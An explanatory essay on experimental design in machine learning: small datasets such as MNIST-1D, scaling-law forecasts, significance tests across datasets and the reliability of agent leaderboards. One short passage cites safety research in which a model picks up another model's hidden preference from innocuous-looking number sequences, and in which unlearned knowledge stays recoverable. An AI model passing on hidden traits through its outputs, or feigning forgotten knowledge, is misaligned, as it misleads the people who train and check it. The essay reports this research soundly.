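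If a stopping rule can matter that much, a gap between two systems written by different people is weak evidence about the ideas behind them. The example strongly supports controlled experiments, but it supports small datasets slightly less, because on a small dataset both packages might have run until they reached the same answer, and nobody would have noticed the problem.

### MNIST-1D

A small dataset also has to be hard enough to show differences between models. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, designed MNIST-1D for this purpose. It replaces images of digits with short one-dimensional signals, which a program generates as follows:

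1. Take one of ten handmade templates, each a line of 12 points that resembles a digit when plotted.
2. Pad it with 36 to 60 more points and shift it by a random distance.
3. Rescale it, add noise and tilt it.
4. Smooth the result and reduce it to 40 points.

The standard version has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. One pass through the training set involves 160,000 numbers, compared with 47 million for MNIST. These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

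| Dataset | Logistic regression | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |
| MNIST-1D | 32 | 68 | 94 | 91 | 96 |
| MNIST-1D, shuffled | 32 | 68 | 56 | 57 | about 30 |

On MNIST, the three neural networks are practically tied. On MNIST-1D, the convolutional network leads the perceptron by 26 points, and the perceptron leads logistic regression by 36. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 94% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points, so these gaps are clear but a one-point improvement would not be. Anyone who needs more precision can generate more test examples.

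The last row is a control in which Greydanus rearranged the 40 points of each signal, keeping all the information but separating neighbouring points. Logistic regression and the perceptron don't use the order of their inputs, and their scores stayed the same. The convolutional network's accuracy fell by 38 percentage points, to below the perceptron's. Its lead on the original data therefore came from its built-in assumption that nearby points are related, which lowered its accuracy when the rearrangement made that assumption false.

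### Lottery tickets and double descent in miniature

Greydanus also used MNIST-1D to study why lottery tickets work. He found a winning ticket by pruning 92% of a network's weights. The ticket kept its advantage when he reversed every signal, which keeps neighbouring points together, but shuffling the points hurt its performance much more. When he kept the mask but drew new starting weights, the ticket still beat the full network, contrary to what Frankle and Carbin had found. In the first layer, the surviving weights were next to each other much more often than expected by chance.

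Greydanus's explanation is that pruning had selected local connections, which a convolutional network has from the start. If he is right, the mask should matter less in networks that are already convolutional. The experiment took two days of a researcher's time, and he lists a search for the same pattern in large networks as a next step. Until someone does that search, his explanation is well supported for this ticket but only a good hypothesis about tickets in general.

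Double descent is when test error falls as a network grows, then rises, then falls again. The peak comes near the size at which the network can only just fit all its training examples. At that size there is essentially one way to fit them, and it is very sensitive to wrong labels. Greydanus found that with a squared-error loss the peak came at n × K parameters, where n is the number of training examples and K the number of outputs, which is 40,000 for 4,000 examples and ten classes. With the usual logarithmic loss it came at n, or 4,000 for the same data. A convolutional network had a much smaller peak in the same place.

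A blog version of the paper, also called *Scaling down Deep Learning*, reports that reproducing double descent takes 25 minutes of computing time. If the squared-error formula held for ImageNet, the peak would be at about 1.3 billion parameters, and tracing the curve would mean training many networks both smaller and larger than that. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (Greydanus and Kobak, 2024) adds an experiment on self-supervised learning and reports that all the experiments run within minutes, often without a graphics processor.

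MNIST-1D is already becoming too easy for some architectures. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (Beebe, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tests a small residual network and two convolutional designs meant to relate distant points in a sequence. Those two designs came close to perfect accuracy after 2,000 training steps. Beebe and colleagues say their results confirm that the dataset is a robust benchmark. It is robust for comparing simple models with advanced ones, but it can hardly distinguish between the best two. Researchers can make it harder by adding noise or larger shifts, which is less easy with a fixed collection of scanned digits.

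### Matching a small dataset to a claim

Small datasets are better suited to studying mechanisms and existence claims than scores and rankings. The shuffled control, for example, is a good test of a mechanism. *Omniscaling to MNIST*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, gives two examples of existence claims from the researcher's own projects.

"Subliminal Learning" found that a language model trained on number sequences from another model could pick up that model's preference for a particular animal, although the numbers seemed unremarkable. To check whether this happens only in language models, the researchers ran a version of the experiment with MNIST classifiers and got the same kind of effect. That one success was enough to show that the effect isn't confined to language models.

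The other project concerned unlearning, which means training a model to behave as if it had never learned something. The team took a network that could recognise all ten digits and trained it to give almost the same outputs as a network that had seen only zeros and ones. The first network still relearned the other eight digits much more easily than the second learned them. This counterexample refutes the idea that matching outputs guarantee the knowledge is gone, and it would be no more valid on a larger dataset.

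Rankings of methods on a small dataset are less likely to hold on other datasets. Greydanus used gradient descent to design a new activation function, the non-linear step that a network applies to each unit's output. It clearly beat the standard functions on MNIST-1D but ranked in the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An exact score on MNIST-1D matters even less, since few people need to classify 40-point signals.

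Even for studying a mechanism, a dataset is useless if it is saturated or lacks the structure the question depends on. MNIST is saturated, so it can't show which of two good convolutional networks is better. Shuffled signals lack the local structure needed to show what convolution is for, and a set of digits has no text with which to test how a model responds to written instructions.

*Omniscaling to MNIST* recommends dropping ideas that fail on MNIST, though it admits that the assumption behind this rule is false because some important properties appear only in large models. A commenter rightly objects that the rule would discard many good ideas, because logistic regression nearly solves MNIST and leaves them nothing to improve. Failure on MNIST counts against a method only if MNIST contains the problem the method is meant to solve.

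### Predicting a large experiment from small ones

Small experiments can also support claims about large models if researchers vary the size in several steps, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict a larger model that they left out of the fit. For the loss of a model with N parameters and D training examples, they often use

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + L∞

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. L∞ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. This kind of curve is called a scaling law.

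In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) tested such a forecast in particle physics, using Transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They fitted the formula to 136 combinations of model size and computing budget, then trained five models with larger budgets.

| Parameters (millions) | Compute, relative to largest fitted budget | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
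|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The forecast is a success, but an error below 1% is less impressive than it sounds because the five losses are so similar. Guessing that every model would do as well as the smallest would have been off by at most 3.6%. The largest error in the table is also bigger than the difference in loss between the 67-million and 126-million models. The forecast is accurate enough for planning a budget, but it might not show which of two similar architectures will perform better.

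A forecast for a much larger language model, with 25 billion parameters, was also close. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model page from an open research project, reports that the forecast was registered in advance, used 300 times less compute than the model itself, and came within 0.2% of the model's final loss. Fits to fewer sizes can be much less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a related formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8% on the larger models, compared with 5% on the models in the fit. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, which seems generous for a fit to two sizes.

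Accurate forecasts don't prove that small experiments lead to the right choice. *DataDecide* (2025) points out that researchers had usually checked their decisions by training only the option they chose. If the result was good, they counted the method as a success without knowing whether the rejected option would have been better.

Researchers can also extrapolate the cause of a problem rather than the loss. In some large Transformers, the attention logits, which determine how strongly one token attends to another, grow until training fails. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that this also happens in small models at high learning rates, and that a remedy used in large models works in small ones too. Every run whose largest logit passed 10,000 failed. They fitted a curve to the largest logit at each model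 size and predicted that, without the remedy, a model with 4.8 billion parameters would fail at a learning rate of 0.01. The model did fail when they trained it, and its largest logit was close to the size the curve predicted.

### When the small results mislead

Too little hyperparameter tuning can obscure the trend across model sizes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With four random hyperparameter settings per size, they saw no trend. They saw one with 64 settings, but needed 256 for an accurate forecast.

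Small models need more tuning than larger ones because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four settings at random therefore has a 28% chance of finding one that good for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With so few tries, small models will tend to look worse than they are, which exaggerates the benefit of size.

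Mistakes at small scale have already affected large models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from scaling laws that model size should grow much faster than the amount of training data. According to Lourie and colleagues, this led developers to train several large language models on too little data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how long to warm up the learning rate.

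Lourie and colleagues then compared two positions for a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady size. Placing them before each block (pre-norm) worked better than placing them after it (post-norm) over the range of sizes tested. For much larger models, the predicted winner depended on whether both designs were assumed to approach the same minimum loss. If they do, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own minimum, post-norm eventually overtakes it. They sensibly trust the curves only near the data. They knew that the field had already settled on pre-norm, so this was an easier test than forecasting an unknown result.

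A method can also fail when researchers move it directly from small models to a large one. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's language model Claude searched for ways to recover a strong model's full ability. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the nine copies reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. These experiments used open models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and found no statistically significant improvement.

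Anthropic cautions that this failure doesn't show that such methods can't scale, because it tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method. But results from only two small model sizes gave no trend from which to predict the failure. In Anthropic's later project, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI researcher worked directly on an early version of a large model, Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72% for the released model. This isn't evidence that results from small models carry over, because the task was different and the search took place on the large model itself.

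### Access to compute

Reviewers who demand results on ImageNet or on models with billions of parameters exclude most researchers outside large companies and rich universities. Greydanus and Kobak recommend MNIST-1D partly because it allows research on a low budget, and Wortsman and colleagues hope their approach will let people study training failures without large resources. Large companies would benefit from small experiments too, since they spend more on experiments than on the final training run, according to research that Lourie and colleagues cite.

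This is a good reason to publish small studies and to judge them by what they claim, but a general conclusion still needs just as much evidence. A ranking from two small datasets is just as uncertain when its author lacked the resources to test a third. Reviewers can often ask for additions that take less compute than a large-scale experiment, such as a control like the shuffled signals or a few more small datasets that differ from the first.

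Careful experiments on small models can also require a lot of compute. Lourie and colleagues say that a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, so testing 256 settings takes at most about eleven days. A model with 34 million parameters needs 64 times as much compute. If training time grows in proportion, testing 256 settings could take almost two years on one processor. By their figures, the comparison of pre-norm and post-norm used about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model.

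The final check at a larger size usually takes the most compute. Wortsman and colleagues could confirm their prediction because they worked at Google DeepMind and could train a model with 4.8 billion parameters. A group without those resources can still publish its fitted curve with a forecast for a model too large for it to train, and a group with more compute can test it.

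## How many datasets and architectures a claim needs

A scaling curve can predict how a method will perform on a larger model of the same kind, but it can't predict performance on satellite images from results on handwritten digits. To support a claim about other kinds of data or other architectures, researchers have to test several of them, and how many they need depends on the conclusion they want to draw.

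### What an inference from a benchmark assumes

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka borrow a method that psychologists use to justify conclusions from test scores. Someone's score on an intelligence test is a measurement, and it takes further assumptions to get from there to a claim about general ability. Benchmarks are similar. If M(F) stands for the measurements of a set of models F, A for the assumptions and I for the conclusion, then

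M(F) and A → I

They list the assumptions (validity conditions) for each kind of conclusion. Three kinds matter most here:

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score or rank holds on new examples from the same source | Test data independent of the models; a random sample from one distribution; enough examples |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Similar results on related problems and data; one measure of success informative about others |
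| Conceptualisation | It holds for the task itself, such as image classification | The problem captures the task; the data represent its classes; the measure reflects success |

Each step builds on the ones above it, so a claim about image classification in general needs all eight conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the conclusion, listing its conditions, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence.

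They apply this to ImageNet and find that the dataset supports conclusions about rankings better than conclusions about scores. They cite the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, in which scores fell but the order of the models hardly changed. They also cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. The competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses, even if the other four had nothing to do with the image. The order of the models is largely the same with one guess or five, but the gaps between them are less stable and shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per image.

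This comparison between rankings and scores is convincing, but Fang et al. and Tuggener et al. found weaker agreement, which should narrow the conclusion further. The evidence still supports the claim that large gains on ImageNet usually carry over to other photographs from the web.

Evidence too weak to support one conclusion can still support another. Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss a competition in which 160 teams used surveys of families to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time, so the competition could not show which method was best. But it could show that all the methods predicted grades poorly, since the best scored only 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

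### Counting wins

The simplest test of a claim that method A usually beats method B is to count the datasets on which A wins. If both methods were equally likely to win on any new dataset, one of them would win on all n independent datasets with probability 2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is the p-value of a two-sided sign test for that result.

If A wins on all n datasets, a one-sided 95% lower bound on its share of wins on other datasets is 0.05^(1/n). With that share, A would have a 5% chance of winning on all n.

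| Datasets, all won by A | p-value | Lower bound on A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 55% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 86% |

With fewer than six datasets, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, even if one method wins on all of them. A method that wins on two datasets could still lose on more than three-quarters of all datasets. The same arithmetic applies to architectures, so winning with two is very little evidence that a method would win with a third.

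With more datasets, a method doesn't have to win on all of them. Nine wins out of ten are enough (p = 0.02), as are 15 out of 20 (p = 0.04). But small studies often miss real advantages. A method that truly wins on 70% of datasets has a 12% chance of winning on all of six and a 42% chance of winning on at least 15 of 20. A non-significant result on six datasets is therefore poor evidence that two methods are equally good.

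A claim about a mechanism needs a different count. To test whether A helps only when there are many classes, someone could run it on three datasets with many classes and three with few, and check whether A's three largest leads are all in the first group. By luck alone, this happens once in 20 times. With four datasets in each group, the four largest leads all fall in the first group by luck once in 70 times. Eight well-chosen datasets can therefore test an explanation fairly well, as long as the two groups don't also differ in some other way.

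### When datasets are related

All these figures assume independent datasets. If A's leads on any two datasets have correlation r, and σ² is the variance of its lead on one dataset, the average lead over n datasets has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the results on n datasets each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n when the datasets are independent, and σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n when every pair of results has correlation r. The n related datasets are therefore worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Four datasets with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6.

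Correlation also makes a win on every dataset much weaker evidence that a method is better. If the leads are normally distributed with r = 0.5, each one behaves like a random number for that dataset minus a random number shared by all the datasets. A wins everywhere if the shared number is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers, and loses everywhere if it is the largest. So when the methods are equally good on average, the chance that one of them wins everywhere is 2/(n + 1). For six datasets that is 29%, compared with 3% if the leads were independent, and it takes 40 datasets to bring the chance below 5%.

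Researchers can't estimate r from a single comparison of two methods, because they can't tell whether an advantage is general or limited to one family of datasets. They can estimate r roughly from published tables that compare many methods, by checking on which datasets the same methods do well.

Olson, La Cava and colleagues (2017) made such a table in *PMLB*, with 13 standard classification methods, all tuned, on 165 datasets. They grouped the datasets by how well each method did on them. Some datasets from the same source ended up together, including most of a family of simulated genetics problems and both of the wine quality datasets. On a fairly large share of the 165, the methods performed nearly the same. One small artificial dataset formed a group of its own. Its label depends on whether the number of inputs switched on is even or odd, so methods that consider each input separately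 can't solve it, while nearest neighbours and gradient boosting do well. Adding a dataset like that to a study reveals more than adding a second wine dataset.

### The Wilcoxon and Friedman tests

The sign test ignores how large each lead is. In 2006, Demšar, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods and the Friedman test for more than two. The Wilcoxon test works as follows:

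1. On each dataset, subtract B's score from A's.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which A lost.
4. Calculate how often random signs would give a total this small or smaller, and double the result for a two-sided test.

Suppose A wins on five of six datasets. The Wilcoxon test ranks the six differences by size and adds up the ranks of A's losses. If A's one loss is the smallest difference, the total is 1. Two of the 64 possible patterns of wins and losses give a total that low, so the two-sided p is 4/64, or 0.06. If the loss is the largest difference, the total is 6. Fourteen patterns give a total that low, so p is 28/64, or 0.44. The sign test ignores the sizes of the differences and gives 0.22 in both cases. Both tests need at least six datasets for p below 0.05, because winning on all of five gives 2/32,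 or 0.06. The Wilcoxon test also treats a two-point lead as equally large on an easy dataset and a hard one, which may not be sensible.

The Friedman test ranks k methods on each of n datasets and checks whether their average ranks R₁, ..., Rₖ differ by more than luck would explain:

χ² = 12n / (k(k + 1)) × (Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)² / 4)

In the earlier invented table with three methods and four datasets, the average ranks were 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5. These ranks give χ² = 2.0 and a p-value of about 0.43, so four datasets are far too few to tell those methods apart.

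A significant Friedman test shows only that some methods differ. To find out which, researchers compare the methods in pairs, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) stresses that researchers need to correct for this whichever pairwise test they use, and considers Bayesian tests better still. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so even a method that beats a rival on every dataset needs at least 11 datasets to pass the sign test. If researchers compare only their own method with the other nine, nine datasets are enough.

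Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that papers typically use three to five datasets, which gives the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests very little power. They describe an alternative from Dror and colleagues, which tests each dataset separately, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset. This works well with few datasets because each test can draw on thousands of examples, but it supports a claim only about those datasets.

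### Variation within one dataset

Even on a single dataset, a method that beats another once may not do so again when the experiment is repeated. Bouthillier and colleagues measured what makes results vary in five cases: a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a network that outlines objects in photographs, the language model BERT on two tasks, and a perceptron that predicts how protein fragments bind. They varied each source of randomness 200 times while keeping the others fixed.

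Drawing a different sample of the data for training and testing caused the most variation. New starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. The team also repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, which caused about as much variance as new starting weights. The total variation was similar to the improvements that papers on these tasks report. Error bars that reflect only different starting weights are therefore too small, even for a claim about a single dataset.

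Repeating the hyperparameter search for each of 100 runs took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for tuning once and reusing the settings. Tuning once works best when everything else varies between runs, including the data split. Runs on the same split are all affected by how easy or hard that split happens to be, so their average is less precise than that of the same number of independent runs. When only the starting weights varied, the average of 100 runs was at most about as precise as the average of two fully independent runs. When everything except the tuning varied, it was as precise as the average of between two and 100 fully independent runs, depending on the task.

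Bouthillier and colleagues propose deciding whether method A beats method B by estimating P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher in a single pair of runs. They count A as better if the confidence interval for this probability has a lower bound above 0.5 and an upper bound above 0.75. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to an average lead of about 0.95 standard deviations. In their simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements of that size and gave false positives about 5% of the time. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% and gave false positives about 10% of the time.

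The upper end of the interval is a lenient standard, since an estimate of 0.65 can pass if it is imprecise enough. The rule is still much better than comparing single runs. It improves internal validity but does not show how A's lead changes from one dataset to another.

### How many datasets make a ranking stable

Benchmark designers want to know how many datasets they need before a whole ranking of methods stops changing. Three papers from 2026 estimate this number from existing results.

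*STRABLE* (2026) covers 108 tables that contain both numbers and text, such as names and product codes. It repeatedly draws two separate groups of tables and ranks the same methods on each. With 54 tables per group, the two rankings had an average Kendall's tau of about 0.86, which means they disagreed on about 7% of pairs of methods. From the trend across group sizes, *STRABLE* estimates a tau of about 0.93 between the ranking on all 108 tables and the ranking on an unlimited supply of similar ones.

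How well the ranking carries over depends heavily on how similar the new tables are. The developers also compared the ranking on the third of the tables with the most words per cell with the ranking on the third with the fewest, and tau was about 0.09. If disagreement shrinks with the square root of the number of tables, as their estimates suggest, two random groups of that size should reach about 0.83. A tau of 0.09 means that the two rankings are nearly unrelated, not reversed, although the developers describe the ranking as almost entirely overturned. Only five of the 108 tables consist mainly of free text, and on those five, large language models are much more useful for encoding the text than they are overall. So the overall ranking, though very stable, is a poor guide for someone with a table that is mainly free text, such as product reviews.

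Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, define external validity as the probability that two independent studies of the same size would get similar results. To measure similarity, they choose a function k (a kernel) that compares the results on two datasets. One kernel considers only the position of a particular method, another only which methods are at the top, and a third the whole ranking. The squared distance between two studies is then

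average k within study 1 + average k within study 2 − 2 × average k between the studies

As the number of datasets n grows, the distance within which 95% of such pairs of studies fall shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so researchers can run a pilot study, fit this curve and read off the n they need. In a simulated example that ranked ways of encoding categories as numbers, the procedure started with 10 datasets and stopped after adding 10 more, because the estimated number needed was 13. With 30 or 40 datasets, the estimate was 12. In a wider analysis of the same encoders, about 15 datasets were enough to produce a stable set of best methods in the typical setting.

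The estimates depend on how much two studies can differ and still count as "similar". If each dataset has a single winner, the squared distance for the best-method kernel is the sum of the squared differences in the methods' shares of wins. Suppose that in one study A wins on 70% of datasets and B on 30%, and in the other A wins on 40% and B on 60%. The distance is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, which is below the limit of 0.45 used for the estimate of 15. The studies would count as similar even though a different method won most often in each. Matteucci and Neumann also found tasks on which most language models failed, so nearly all of them tied and the ranking seemed valid at any sample size. They point out that the estimates apply to new datasets only if the pilot datasets represent them.

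Researchers may need fewer datasets if they choose them well. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, describe each dataset by features that don't depend on the methods being compared, then choose datasets that differ as much as possible. On 112 time series datasets with 35 methods, the best selection strategy needed five datasets to reach a Spearman's rho of 0.95 with the full ranking.

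That is the average over repeated trials, so an individual choice of five can do worse. A typical successful strategy needed 11 time series datasets or 12 language tasks for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach a rho of at least 0.90. For recommender systems, no strategy reached that level with 20 datasets, and choosing at random worked about as well as any other strategy. Random choice also did well for time series, with a rho of about 0.92 averaged over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with 0.95 for the best strategy.

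A subset that ranks 31 models well overall can still be a bad choice for finding the best one. On the language tasks, the strategy with the highest average rho scored only 0.44 on mean reciprocal rank, which depends on how near the top the best model lands, while random choice scored 0.64.

These estimates range from five datasets to more than 100 because the studies used different thresholds for agreement and compared different sets of methods. None of the estimates concerns neural networks for images, so they are at best a rough guide for the studies in earlier sections. Running a pilot study is more reliable than copying a number from another field.

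### More tasks on agent leaderboards

Adding tasks makes a ranking more certain only if the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied leaderboards for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. The team analysed almost 30,000 attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks.

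They define the reliability of a model ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT / T + σ²_MS / S + σ²_e / (T × S))

where T is the number of tasks and S the number of scaffolds. σ²_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ²_MT and σ²_MS are the variances of each model's advantage on particular tasks and with particular scaffolds, and σ²_e is the rest. Unlimited tasks remove every term with T in it but leave σ²_MS / S. If σ²_MS is twice σ²_M and there are two scaffolds, reliability can never exceed 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Ten scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.83.

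On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. One web-browsing benchmark already had 300 tasks, and adding more would have raised its reliability from 0.148 to at most 0.153. Rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold) were much more reliable, at 0.94 or above, because they are meant to include the scaffold's effect.

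Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the estimated reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for all the tasks. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of how much scaffolds matter are imprecise. The formula doesn't depend on those estimates, and the same reasoning applies to image classifiers tested with only two architectures.

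### Designing the comparison

Authors first have to decide which datasets and architectures their claim should cover. "Image classification" is too vague, but "small and medium-sized collections of colour photographs, with networks trained from scratch" is specific enough for readers to tell whether it includes their own problem. Authors can't randomly sample from all the datasets and architectures that fit such a description, but they can list the datasets they considered and explain how they chose among them before seeing any results.

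The datasets should differ in the properties most likely to affect the result. For image classifiers, earlier studies suggest that these are the number of classes, the source and size of the images, and the number of training examples. The architectures should differ too, since testing a ResNet and a vision transformer provides more information than testing two ResNets.

Each method should then run on every dataset with every architecture, even though this estimates the average advantage less precisely than giving each dataset its own architecture. With the standard deviations from the opening section and 20 runs per method, ten datasets crossed with two architectures gave a standard error of 0.48 points, while twenty datasets, each with its own architecture, would give 0.26. But if A failed on one of those twenty, nobody could tell whether the dataset or the architecture was responsible,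 and 20 truly different architectures would be hard to find.

Both methods need the same number of tuning trials, over ranges that suit each. The paper should also report the result for every combination, including runs that failed to train.

For a general claim, the variance formula from the opening section favours spending a fixed number of runs on new datasets before new seeds. The exception is when each new dataset has a large fixed cost. Suppose it takes c additional runs for tuning, and we use one architecture. The most efficient number of seeds per dataset is then

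√(c × var(e) / var(u))

If each dataset takes 20 tuning runs, and results have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds and 1.0 across datasets, the best number of seeds per dataset is 1.3, so one seed is close to ideal. If results varied as much across seeds as across datasets, the best number would be 4.5. A claim about one particular dataset always needs several seeds.

### A plan for 40 runs

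Suppose we want to know whether a new training procedure, A, beats the established one, B, for training networks from scratch on small and medium-sized colour image datasets. We can do at most 40 final runs, which is enough to run each procedure once on each of ten datasets with each of two architectures (ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer).

Four of the datasets come from the web: CIFAR-100 and collections of aircraft, food and textures. The other six show museum beetles, skin lesions, coral reefs, power lines, cassava leaves and animals in camera traps. We leave out CIFAR-10 because it comes from the same collection as CIFAR-100, a second skin dataset because it would be closely related to the first, and the cracked walls because every network classifies them almost perfectly.

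Trying five settings for each procedure and architecture on one spare dataset adds 20 tuning runs. The settings then stay fixed, so the conclusion applies to procedures used without retuning. Trying five settings for every combination of procedure, architecture and dataset would take 200 runs and would instead test which procedure is better after tuning. Every dataset gets a new seed and a new split into training and test images, and both procedures use the same split.

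Before the first run, we write down that the main test will count the datasets on which A wins after averaging over the two architectures. We also write down that we will compare web images with the rest. The table shows A's lead in percentage points in three invented outcomes. The first two result columns show the first two outcomes, averaged over both architectures, and the last two show the third outcome for each architecture separately.

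| Dataset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3, ResNet-18 | Outcome 3, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Aircraft | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Food | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| Textures | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Beetles | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Skin lesions | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Coral reefs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Power lines | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
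| Cassava leaves | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Camera traps | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| **Mean** | **0.80** | **0.28** | **1.15** | **−0.29** |

In outcome 1, A wins on all ten datasets (p = 0.002), and we suppose its leads are similar with both architectures. The spread of the ten leads gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1 points for the average lead. We could write: "With ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, A was more accurate than B on all ten datasets, by an average of 0.8 points, and we expect it to win on most similar datasets." We have to name the two architectures because the interval accounts for variation between datasets but not between architectures. It is also valid only if the ten datasets are close to independent. If their leads had a correlation of 0.5, one procedure or the other would win on all ten by luck 18% of the time, so we should explain why we think the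 correlation is low.

In outcome 2, A has the higher average but wins on only five of the ten datasets, and the interval for its average lead runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. We can't claim that A is better in general. But its four largest leads are on the four web datasets, which would happen by luck once in 210 times. Because we planned this comparison, we could write: "A did better on the web images we tested but not on the others, and we found no clear advantage overall." We still wouldn't know why, because most of our web datasets also have many classes and most of the others have few. The beetles have 291 classes but don't come from the web, and A lost on them, which suggests that the source of the images matters more than the number of classes. One dataset with one run per architecture is weak evidence for that, so the next experiment should use web images with few classes.

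Outcome 3 shows why authors should report every combination. Averaged over the two architectures, A leads on all ten datasets, as in outcome 1. But it leads on all ten with ResNet-18 and on only three with the transformer. We could write that A improved ResNet-18 on all ten datasets, by an average of 1.15 points, but did not improve a small vision transformer. The ResNet-18 result supports a fairly broad claim about datasets but not about convolutional networks, since we tested only one such network. With the transformer, A did worse on seven of the ten datasets, which is too few (p = 0.34) to show that it makes transformers worse.
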